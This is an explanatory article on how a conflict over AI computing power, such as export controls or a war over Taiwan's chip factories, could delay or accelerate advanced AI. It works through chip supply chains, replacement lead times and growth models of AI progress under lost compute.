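# Conflict over computing power and its effect on the race to advanced AI

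## What computing power is, and how a conflict over it could slow or speed AI

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do the enormous amounts of arithmetic needed to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A handful of companies in a few countries make these chips, and governments now treat the chips as a strategic good. A conflict over compute is any contest in which one party tries to seize, deny, destroy or divert computing resources that another wants. It can range from a licence requirement to a missile strike on a chip factory. It is unclear whether such a conflict would delay or hasten the development of advanced AI, by how much, and to whose advantage.

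### What AI chips do and where they come from

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs many simple calculations at once, and training or running a model consists mostly of such calculations. One chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven, and a frontier AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks the industry. Researchers usually measure computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, so a faster chip counts as more than one.

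Developers use compute to train models, to run experiments on how best to train them, and to serve users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development (R&D) compute. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on trials, synthetic data and models that were never released. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. In a shortage, a developer can protect its research for a while by turning customers away, but it then loses revenue that pays for its next chips.

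Designing an accelerator takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others then send their design files to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips at its fabs in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that accelerators need. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into one unit.

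The components of AI chips cost little compared with total spending on AI. Epoch AI estimates that the components in accelerators from four large designers cost roughly $53 billion in 2025, a year when companies spent hundreds of billions on AI chips and data centres. The capacity to make these parts is scarce, and extra spending expands it only slowly.

Finished chips still need a building and electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. Connecting to the grid is the usual cause of delay. In the paper's financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its life, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. The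 slowest step in the supply chain limits how fast computing power can grow, and in late 2025 that step was probably the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate was closer to sixfold. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

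Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of what existed that December came from chips less than a year old. If a conflict stopped the chip factories, installed chips would keep running and stay useful for years. The median leading chip was still training frontier models 3.9 years after its release. But the industry would lose the growth that new chips provide, which at 2025's pace would triple the stock in a year.

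### Who is racing

Five American developers have the most compute. At the end of 2025 OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are Epoch AI's median estimates, and they are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. Anthropic has been gaining on OpenAI since then. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

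Their Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance, have far less hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes for itself. Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Yet the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports a general view that American models lead China's by only months, though the true size of the lead is hard to assess. On cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Seven times the compute has therefore produced a lead of less than a year, which is evidence against treating a country's share of the world's chips as a measure of its position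 in the race.

Denain and Wu suggest that part of the explanation is that a follower can learn which ideas work from publications, rumour and the leader's own models, and skip the experiments that failed. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for this purpose. The spending data fit this explanation only loosely. MiniMax did devote a larger share of its R&D compute to final training, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

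Private investment drives the American AI effort and state planning drives the Chinese one, according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026), which also reasonably warns that the word "race" oversimplifies both countries' aims. Still, the two governments increasingly act like rivals over the supply of computing power. In November 2026 Washington restricted China's access to data centres in third countries, and a summit in Shenzhen ended without extending the trade truce that expires in January, according to The Straits Times' *The chip war’s next battleground* (2026).

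### Four forms of conflict

The mildest form of conflict over computing power is trade denial, in which a government blocks the sale of chips, of the machines and materials used to make them, or of remote access to them. The United States has used export controls this way against China since 2022. A government can also restrict its own companies. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would bar Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign fabs to make their advanced chips. Trade denial leaves the fabs running but changes who gets the chips.

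A blockade or seizure of chip factories stops supply to the blockading power's friends and enemies alike. Taiwan is the obvious target because of its share of production. It is doubtful that an invader could use captured factories. According to Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource*, ASML reportedly builds a switch into its most advanced machines that can disable them remotely, and an American army journal has published a proposal to bomb TSMC's factories if China invades. Kumar compares this to July 1940, when the Royal Navy sank French warships at Mers-el-Kébir to keep them from Germany.

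Physical or cyber attack is the only form of conflict that can destroy computing power already installed as well as new production. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) describes a small precedent. During the war that began in February 2026, Iran struck Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf and threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI. The sites it hit were not AI data centres, but the strikes on Amazon's interrupted service.

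The last form of conflict can occur within a single country, where AI developers compete with other buyers for chips, memory and power. A government can decide by decree who gets them. In 2025, demand for AI chips raised the price of memory for phones, cars and games consoles. This competition moves compute, or the parts for it, from one use to another without destroying any.

One form of conflict over computing power can lead to another. Taiwan's hold on chip production has long seemed to act as a "silicon shield" against attack, since an attacker would lose its own supply of chips too. An article in the security journal Lawfare suggests that American export controls may be weakening this protection, because China has less to lose if it cannot buy Taiwan's best chips. The Council on Foreign Relations article gives chips less weight in Beijing's thinking, because China's claim to the island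 is much older than the AI industry and does not depend on economic gain. If that is right, chip production never gave Taiwan much protection.

### How a conflict delays AI, and how it speeds it

Losing chips is the most obvious cause of delay. A developer with fewer chips must run fewer experiments and smaller training runs, or give up revenue to protect its research.

War also draws money and labour away. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of insuring $100 million of property in the Gulf against war rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million. Builders there may have to offer engineers hazard pay, and shipping problems at Emirati ports delayed materials. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a long war that delays construction by a year, raises building costs by a fifth and adds a yearly war premium of 1% of capital spending. In their model, a data centre in the Emirates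 is worth 3.5% more than an American one in peacetime, but 7.8% less in such a war. That drop is enough to send new projects elsewhere but unlikely to ruin one that is half built.

Investors can also pull back before any chips are lost. Capital spending now takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits, so they have less spare money to sustain the build-out than their size suggests. Chipmakers are better protected. TSMC's electricity bill in 2024 was under 3% of its revenue, and Epoch AI argues from margins like these that the most profitable fabs will outbid everyone else for scarce power or gas. A general shock would therefore first hit data-centre firms with weak finances and industries unrelated to AI.

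A conflict could also speed up AI development, partly through state funding. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip and AI supply chain since 2014 and added a package worth up to $47.5 billion in 2024. Rivalry also pushes a country to build its own versions of what it can no longer buy. Huawei developed its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain after American controls cut it off from TSMC. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, which shows that this kind of substitution can create a real industry but works slowly.

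Centralisation could have a much faster effect. The five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used only 10% to 15%. The rest went to ranking posts and advertisements, serving cloud customers and running smaller models. If the US government gave every AI chip in the country to a single project, that project would have about five to seven times as much compute as OpenAI had. OpenAI's compute has recently been growing fourfold a year, so this would be a one-time jump of fourteen to seventeen months. This is close to the most a country could gain, because no government would switch off every other use, and chips scattered over many sites do not work as one machine.

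The effect of urgency is harder to quantify. A government that feels threatened can waive permits and move data centres to the front of the grid queue, as officials in the Emirates already can. Emirati and American building times differ by only two months, which suggests that these measures would save the United States little time on a typical project. A threatened government can also relax safety rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a tighter race puts more pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety and that a clear lead relieves it. Their paper advocates extending the democratic lead, so they have a reason to favour this argument, but the mechanism is plausible. It also implies that a conflict's effect on caution depends on who is ahead afterwards.

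The causes that slow AI act sooner than most of those that speed it up. A blockade cuts off chips within weeks, while a new fab or a domestic rival to Nvidia takes years to build. Centralising computing power can speed up AI sooner, but it only redistributes what already exists. A severe conflict would therefore most likely delay AI at first, with any acceleration coming later, if at all.

### The world's pace and one side's lead

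The absolute pace is how soon anyone reaches advanced AI, and the relative lead is how far one side is ahead of the other. The same event can push the two in different directions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leader has 70 units of compute and a follower has 10, close to the American and Chinese shares, and that a year of undisturbed buying would multiply both by 2.5.

| What happens during the year | Leader | Follower | Total | Leader's multiple |
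|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 175 | 25 | 200 | 7.0 |
| Trade denial: the follower gets only the third of its new chips that it makes at home, and the leader buys the rest | 185 | 15 | 200 | 12.3 |
| Blockade of foreign chips, where only the follower can make a third of its new chips at home | 70 | 15 | 85 | 4.7 |
| Blockade of foreign chips, where only the leader can make a third of its new chips at home | 105 | 10 | 115 | 10.5 |

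In the last case, the world has little more than half the compute it would have had, and the leader is further ahead than if nothing had happened. Trade denial widens the lead without changing the world's total compute. The effect of a blockade depends on who has their own supply.

The evidence is mixed on whether China or the United States is more exposed to a chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, so it describes whole economies better than it describes AI laboratories. The comparison may be different for laboratories, since Nvidia's newest platform relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, while Huawei has had to learn to do without TSMC. An advantage in compute also does not translate neatly into months of lead, since Chinese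 developers have kept up well using a seventh of the hardware. If a chip shortage stalls the leader, its followers have time to copy what it has already done.

### Evidence without a precedent

No state has yet fought a war over compute, so every estimate of its effect is indirect. Supply calculations are the most reliable, because engineers know roughly what each factory makes and how long a new one takes to build, but they don't predict how governments would react. Growth models estimate how many years a loss of chips would delay AI. Those estimates depend on how far better methods can replace missing compute, which nobody has been able to test at scale. Simulated attacks and game theory help researchers work out what each side would be tempted to do, under rules the designers chose. Forecasters estimate the probability of events that the other methods assume, but their forecasts are only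 as good as their understanding of a situation none of them has seen.

The chip disputes since 2022 and the Iran war of 2026 involved the chip industry itself, but they were mild, and TSMC never stopped work. Evidence on severe conflict has to come from older cases, such as the wartime atomic bomb projects, where states under great pressure fought over scarce materials and the outcome is known. Those cases involved different technology, and historians tend to choose the dramatic examples. Statistical studies of blockades and shortages correct for that by averaging over many cases. Most of those cases involve goods such as food, fuel and steel, which a country uses up and must keep replacing, while the chips it already has keep working after shipments stop.

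## What a war over Taiwan would remove from the chip supply, and how long replacement would take

A war that closed Taiwan's factories would stop most of the world's production of new AI chips. The stoppage might last months if the factories survived a blockade intact, and would probably last four or five years if they did not.

### What Taiwan makes

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chips. Most of that capacity is in Taiwan. "Advanced" here means the processes sold as 3 to 5 nanometres, which current AI chips use. (The nanometre numbers are names for generations of technology, not measurements.) Lower figures for Taiwan usually use a wider definition. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (van Gerven) reports an older estimate of 68% from the market researcher TrendForce, for all processes at 16 nanometres and below. TrendForce put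 Taiwan's share at 80% for processes that use extreme ultraviolet light, the most advanced kind of lithography.

AI needs little of this capacity. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025, but more than 90% of both its high-bandwidth memory and its CoWoS, the type of advanced packaging that AI chips use. Fabs made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for that year's chips, so AI took roughly 400,000. TSMC's competitors made about 330,000, a tenth of the total. In theory, a government that diverted all of those from phones and laptops could have met most of AI's demand for wafers.

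Moving Taiwan's chip production to other manufacturers would not work that well in practice. A chip is designed for one manufacturer's process, and Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, a business analyst's essay, says that getting it to work on a new process takes years. Demand for AI wafers has also grown, and The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US15 trillion by 2030* reports a TSMC projection that it would rise elevenfold between 2022 and 2026. Still, there is some slack in the supply of processors.

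Almost no packaging capacity could be diverted to AI from other uses, because AI already takes nearly all of it. TSMC is also adding most of its new packaging capacity in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi county into one of the largest packaging bases in the world. A war would therefore harm AI more by closing the packaging plants than by closing the fabs, at least at first. But packaging is quicker to expand. According to Epoch AI's figures, CoWoS packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, faster than anyone has ever expanded leading-edge fabs.

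High-bandwidth memory is the part of the chip supply chain least exposed to a war over Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung have their main memory factories in South Korea, though Micron, the American supplier, has large ones in Taiwan. Most of the memory supply would survive unless the fighting spread or closed Korean shipping routes, but there would be few processors to use it with.

### What factories elsewhere can make

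TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. The Standard reports that its yields (the share of chips that work) are comparable to those in Taiwan, and that TSMC expected Arizona's output to rise 1.8-fold in 2026. The fab can make processors for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips but can't finish them. Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, quotes David Feith, a former White House official, who dismissed a rumour that America would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months, saying that the Arizona wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

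The rest of TSMC's Arizona site is years away from full production. In late 2022 the company was building its second fab there and planned to make 3-nanometre chips in it in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). It now expects to start in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on its October earnings call. The third fab will receive its equipment from September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), and TSMC aims for production there by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the company gave no production date for it and that work on Arizona's first advanced packaging plant began only this year. Two packaging plants may open by 2028, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). Until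 then, a large share of Arizona's AI wafers could not be packaged if war broke out.

Besides TSMC, only Intel and Samsung are near the leading edge. In the first quarter of 2026, Intel had a 2-nanometre laptop processor on the market and Samsung had a 2-nanometre phone processor, which TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) describes as a challenge to TSMC's dominance. Large customers have been slow to switch. In October 2026, DIGITIMES (2026) reported that Samsung was relying on its older 4- and 5-nanometre lines because negotiations over 2-nanometre orders were taking a long time. According to Stratechery, customers are reluctant because the processor is a small part of a system's cost, so switching would save little and put the whole product at risk. A war would immediately remove that objection, but customers would still have to do the engineering work of moving their designs.

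Officials and analysts disagree sharply about how much chip production the United States will have by 2029. President Trump has spoken of 50% of the chip market by the time he leaves office, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain moved to America, which Taiwan's negotiator called impossible, as Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026) reports. Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic institute, expects less than 15% of TSMC's advanced production to be in America by 2029, according to Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026). Taiwan's economics ministry gives about the same share for 2030 and 20% for 2036, TrendForce (2026) reports. SemiMedia cites TrendForce's own forecast of 28% for 2030.

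Part of the gap between 15% and 28% probably comes from different definitions. The ministry's shares for Taiwan and the United States add up to 100%, so they seem to cover only TSMC, while TrendForce counts every company, including Samsung with its Korean fabs. Taiwan's officials also have a motive to play down the move, because they want the island to stay indispensable. But TSMC's building plans fit their numbers far better than they fit Trump's. The company has committed $265 billion to Arizona, but over the next several years it is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad.

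### Whether a captured fab would run

Yadav and Reason examined whether an invader could take Taiwan's fabs intact in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre that draws on sources up to 2023. They think Taiwan is unlikely to blow up its own fabs, since the threat would not deter Beijing and carrying it out would wreck the economy and perhaps morale. They consider quiet sabotage more credible. For example, staff could damage the photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, in ways an occupier would struggle to detect. The head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau has compared the industry to a golden hen that would lay no eggs for China.

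The fabs would be fragile even without sabotage. TSMC's list of long-time equipment suppliers includes American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), Dutch ones (ASML and ASM) and a Japanese one (Tokyo Electron). An occupier would need all three countries to keep sending spare parts and engineers. Yadav and Reason write that the most advanced lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without someone tending them. ASML can also reportedly switch them off remotely. Much of what the fabs' staff know about keeping yields high is not written down.

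This argument has weak points. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan could organise an evacuation of its key engineers, so many would still be on the island, and some might work under occupation. They also doubt that sanctions would hold for long. China's own experienced chip engineers could strip some machines to repair others. Even fabs that ran badly could be useful to an occupier. TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity, and AI used about 12% of the world total in 2025, so captured fabs running at a tenth of capacity could have supplied three-quarters of the wafers for the world's AI chips that year, though the occupier would still lack Korean memory. A captured fab would probably produce little in its first year or two, but the assumption that it would never produce anything is much less safe.

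### How long replacement takes

Lead times in the chip industry range from zero to about five years, depending on how far back in the supply chain a buyer has to go. Epoch AI compiled the estimates below for an article on why compute growth might slow in peacetime. The middle column shows how much one AI developer would be investing in compute when each step becomes its main obstacle, not the price of the step itself.

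| Step | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade an existing fab substantially | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

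In a war over Taiwan, the second row would no longer apply, because there would be few new chips to buy at any price. How quickly supply recovered would depend on the times in the fab rows. Upgrading a fab takes two years, mainly because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, after which engineers must install them and raise the yield. A new fab takes roughly three years to build, plus time for permits and preparation, according to Epoch AI.

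TSMC's record in Arizona fits the longer estimate. The company announced its first fab there in 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024. The second will have taken nearly five years from the start of construction if it opens on the current schedule. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, says a fab normally takes two to three years to build, so he expects record spending in 2026 to add much supply only in 2028 and 2029. Developing a new generation of technology as well takes five to seven years, Wei told analysts on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and there are "no shortcuts". TSMC has an interest in discouraging rivals, but the Arizona dates support his account.

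A wartime government could cut some of the delay in building fabs by waiving paperwork under an emergency decree. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical, but a fab is much harder to rush. Toolmakers could also send the machines intended for those 13 Taiwanese plants to half-finished fabs in Arizona and Japan, where TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips from 2028. However, most of the people best able to start up those fabs live in Taiwan. Partial recovery after about two years seems plausible, mostly from upgraded fabs, buildings that already stand and new packaging plants. Replacing everything Taiwan makes would take at least the four to five years in the table.

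If a blockade left the factories undamaged, buyers might receive another two months of chips that had already left the island when it began. They would then wait at least four months after it ended for the first chips made from scratch. According to Epoch AI, AI processors leave the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and go through packaging about eight weeks before.

### Lost production against lost stock

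Because the chip industry grows so fast, stopping production does more lasting damage than destroying installed chips.

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute starts at 1, stock and production both grow 2.5-fold a year, and nobody retires old chips. Without disruption, the stock reaches 6.25 after two years, of which 5.25 is new production. In case A, a war cuts production to a tenth of its normal path. Two years then add only 0.525, bringing the stock to about 1.5. The world would otherwise have reached that level in less than six months, so it is about 1.5 years behind. In case B, attackers destroy nine-tenths of the initial stock but the fabs keep working. After two years the stock is 5.35 (0.1 plus 5.25), and the world is only about 0.2 years behind.

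| Time after the attack | Undisturbed stock | A: production cut to a tenth | Years behind | B: nine-tenths of stock destroyed | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 1.15 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 years | 6.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.35 | 0.2 |
| 3 years | 15.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 14.7 | 0.1 |

Over two years, closing the fabs would reduce computing power more than destroying today's chips, because 84% of the compute that would exist by the end of that period has not been made yet, and closing the fabs would remove most of it. Developers would have 41% of the computing they would otherwise have had over the two years if the fabs closed (case A), and 69% if today's chips were destroyed (case B). Destroying chips would do more damage only for about the first nine months, so an attacker who cared about a contest lasting half a year would prefer to hit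 data centres.

These results depend heavily on the growth rate. If stock and production grew only 1.5-fold a year, case A would leave the world 1.7 years behind after two years, not much worse than before, but case B would leave it 1.3 years behind. There are reasons to expect slower growth eventually. Epoch AI argues in its article on lead times that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year of waiting, and on that basis it moved its date for a trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to 2035. So far OpenAI's spending has grown faster than the article assumed. A war could itself slow growth if frightened investors stopped paying for data centres.

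Case A is too optimistic in assuming that the surviving tenth of production keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, because TSMC had planned much of that growth for Taiwan. If surviving output stayed flat, the stock after two years would be 1.2 and the world would be 1.8 years behind.

Case B also understates the delay, because it assumes that buildings with power would be ready for the new chips. An attack that destroyed nine-tenths of the stock would also wreck buildings, substations and perhaps power plants, which take one to three years to rebuild. If new chips sat in warehouses for two years, the world would be 4.5 years behind on the day the buildings reopened, and would then catch up as fast as engineers could install the chips. All these delays are in hardware only. AI developers would keep improving their methods with the chips they had, so AI progress would slow by less.

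### What each side would lose

The United States has the most to lose because it buys the most. Its developers could not escape the shortage by switching between American chip designers, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometre processes. OpenAI has also turned to TSMC for its first in-house chip, Jalapeño, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Servers depend on Taiwan too. AMD's Helios system relies on Taiwanese firms, including Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec, for packaging and assembly. The council doubts that factories in the United States will make a meaningful difference before the AI contest reaches a decisive stage, partly because of shortages of labour and water.

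China would lose less compute, but a larger share of its supply than its drive for self-sufficiency suggests. The Nvidia chips it gets, whether imported legally or smuggled, come from the same Taiwanese production lines as everyone else's. In early 2026 Washington moved to allow sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that exporters must show these sales will not reduce the capacity available to American customers. No exporter could meet that condition in a wartime shortage, so legal sales would end even without a new ban. Smuggling might continue, but smugglers would bid for a much smaller supply against American companies with far more money.

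Huawei's production would continue because it does not depend on TSMC. America would still be ahead in compute, but by much less. In the earlier illustration, if the leader's supply of new chips fell to a tenth for two years and the follower kept only the third of its new chips that it made at home, the leader would go from having seven times the follower's compute to just under four times. But China's fabs run on Dutch, American and Japanese machines, so a wartime ban on parts and servicing would gradually reduce their output.

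## Growth models: how much slower AI progress becomes with less compute

If a war set the world back a year and a half in chips, it might set AI back by less, because better methods get the same capability from less compute. But finding better methods takes experiments, which also need compute. Growth models, which borrow most of their equations from the economics of innovation, estimate how much a chip shortage would slow this search.

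### When compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures AI progress by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to models and human professionals, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time the humans needed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is. The model usually finishes in much less than two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

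The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of current methods, A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second gives the speed at which methods improve. It depends on experimental compute, E, and on how good the methods already are:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. The equation has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute is what holds research back. This assumption rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing the research would improve AI on a fixed stock of chips, and each generation would speed up the next.

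If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at λ/β times that rate. The growth of the time horizon is then

γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more effective compute. Slower growth in compute therefore does damage twice, once through smaller training runs and again through slower research. Both the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and in this model that can only happen if γ is constant. It follows that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen.

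Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With those values, a tenfold increase in R&D compute multiplies the horizon by between seven and eight. Almost half of that increase, measured in logarithms, comes through better methods.

In the earlier example of a war that cut chip production to a tenth, compute grew less in two years than it normally does in six months. Under the proportional rule, AI would also make less than six months' normal progress in those two years, and better methods would not offset any of the slowdown.

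The proportional rule overstates the damage in the first year or two, because it holds only once research has adjusted to the new growth rate. If compute stopped growing, methods would keep improving under the second equation, though more and more slowly, while under the proportional rule they would stop improving. Whitfill and colleagues say the adjustment takes months, but that is because compute has been growing so fast. It would take much longer after a sudden stop.

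They also tested one part of the theory. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models built with the same methods. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 both come in several sizes built in nearly the same way. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (R² = 0.906). The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all its sizes on the same amount of text, which changed the ratio of text to model size. Adjusting for that raised R² to 0.949.

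The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and METR's tasks were run on Llama with less care than usual. A more basic limitation is that models in one family share their methods, so the test cannot show whether methods improve more slowly when compute is short. That half of the theory matters most in a conflict.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because the harder milestone is further in the future, so more of the progress toward it has to happen after compute growth slows.

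Two of their robustness checks change the result in opposite directions. Adding human researchers to the second equation weakens the effect slightly, so that halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%. Letting γ decline as compute grows, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, makes the delays much longer. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability then arrives seven years late, compared with two in the main version. The exact dates deserve little weight because a small change in the shape of one curve moves them by years.

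### When most of the compute disappears

An attack or seizure could remove compute a developer already has. Suppose a developer loses 90% of its R&D compute, with the loss spread evenly across experiments, automated researchers and training new models.

Many growth models measure capability as all the training compute ever used, multiplied by the efficiency of today's methods. This works badly when a developer suddenly loses compute. If the loss reduces the total tenfold, the developer's best AI model becomes ten times worse overnight, even though it still exists. If the total stays the same, every new method improves training runs that ended years ago, without any new compute. It is more realistic to apply each new method only to compute used after its discovery.

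The effective compute already built into the developer's best model is Q, the training compute the developer uses each year is T, and the efficiency of its software is S. Q increases by T × S each year, so capability grows at the rate T × S / Q. Right after the loss of compute, T is a tenth of what it was, so progress is ten times slower. But S keeps rising, so progress speeds up until capability and software efficiency grow at the same rate.

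How fast software improves depends on research effort divided by S^b, where b, like β above, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Losing the compute cuts research effort by a factor m, which is usually less than ten because research also depends on people and on ideas that need little testing.

Now compare two developers with equally capable models, one that kept all its compute and one that has a tenth of it. Neither gets any more. Let N be how many times slower the poorer one is. Since the growth rate is T × S / Q and Q is the same for both, the poorer developer's software must be 10/N times as good as the richer one's. It has had to find more of its capability through cleverness, so it has already used up more of the easy ideas, which slows its research by a further factor of (10/N)^b. In total

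N = m × (10/N)^b,

and solving for N gives

N = m^(1/(1+b)) × 10^(b/(1+b)).

With illustrative values of m = 4 and b = 0.5, the slowdown N is about 5.4, and the poorer developer's software is 1.8 times as good as the richer one's at the same level of capability. The slowdown would be m if ideas never got harder to find (b = 0), and would approach the full factor of ten if they got harder extremely fast.

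| Fall in research effort (m) | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

The AI Futures Model is a forecasting group's simulation of how AI might automate its own development. In 2026, simulations with a version of this model showed a tenfold cut in compute slowing AI progress by a median factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. For a cut made two years before AI can fully automate coding, the median was closer to five.

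That interval is wide mainly because the current pace of software improvement is so uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues' data imply that methods become 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Epoch AI warns that relaxing doubtful statistical assumptions can change some estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that much of what researchers count as better algorithms may be better training data. The estimate of six also rests partly on expert opinion, because the other important input to the simulations, how strongly research depends on experimental compute, came from a poll of AI researchers.

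The formula probably underestimates the slowdown in a short conflict, because it describes progress after the recovery, and the recovery is slow. With m = 4, b = 0.5 and software that had been improving tenfold a year, progress is ten times slower on the first day, a little under eight times slower after a year, and almost six times slower after five years. The growth model also treats AI development as one continuous training run. A developer that had to train a new AI model from scratch with a tenth of its compute would fall further behind.

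N applies to whichever side loses the compute. If two rivals both lost nine-tenths of their compute and neither rebuilt, a follower that could have closed the leader's lead in six months through its own research would need about three years, on the median estimate. It could close the lead sooner by copying the leader's methods, so an even loss would make copying more valuable.

### From a slowdown to a delay

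A sixfold slowdown does not mean that advanced AI takes six times as long to arrive, because the comparison assumes that both developers' compute stays constant. In peacetime, compute grows, so progress without an attack is faster than the comparison assumes. After an attack, the victim would rebuild, which would shorten the disruption.

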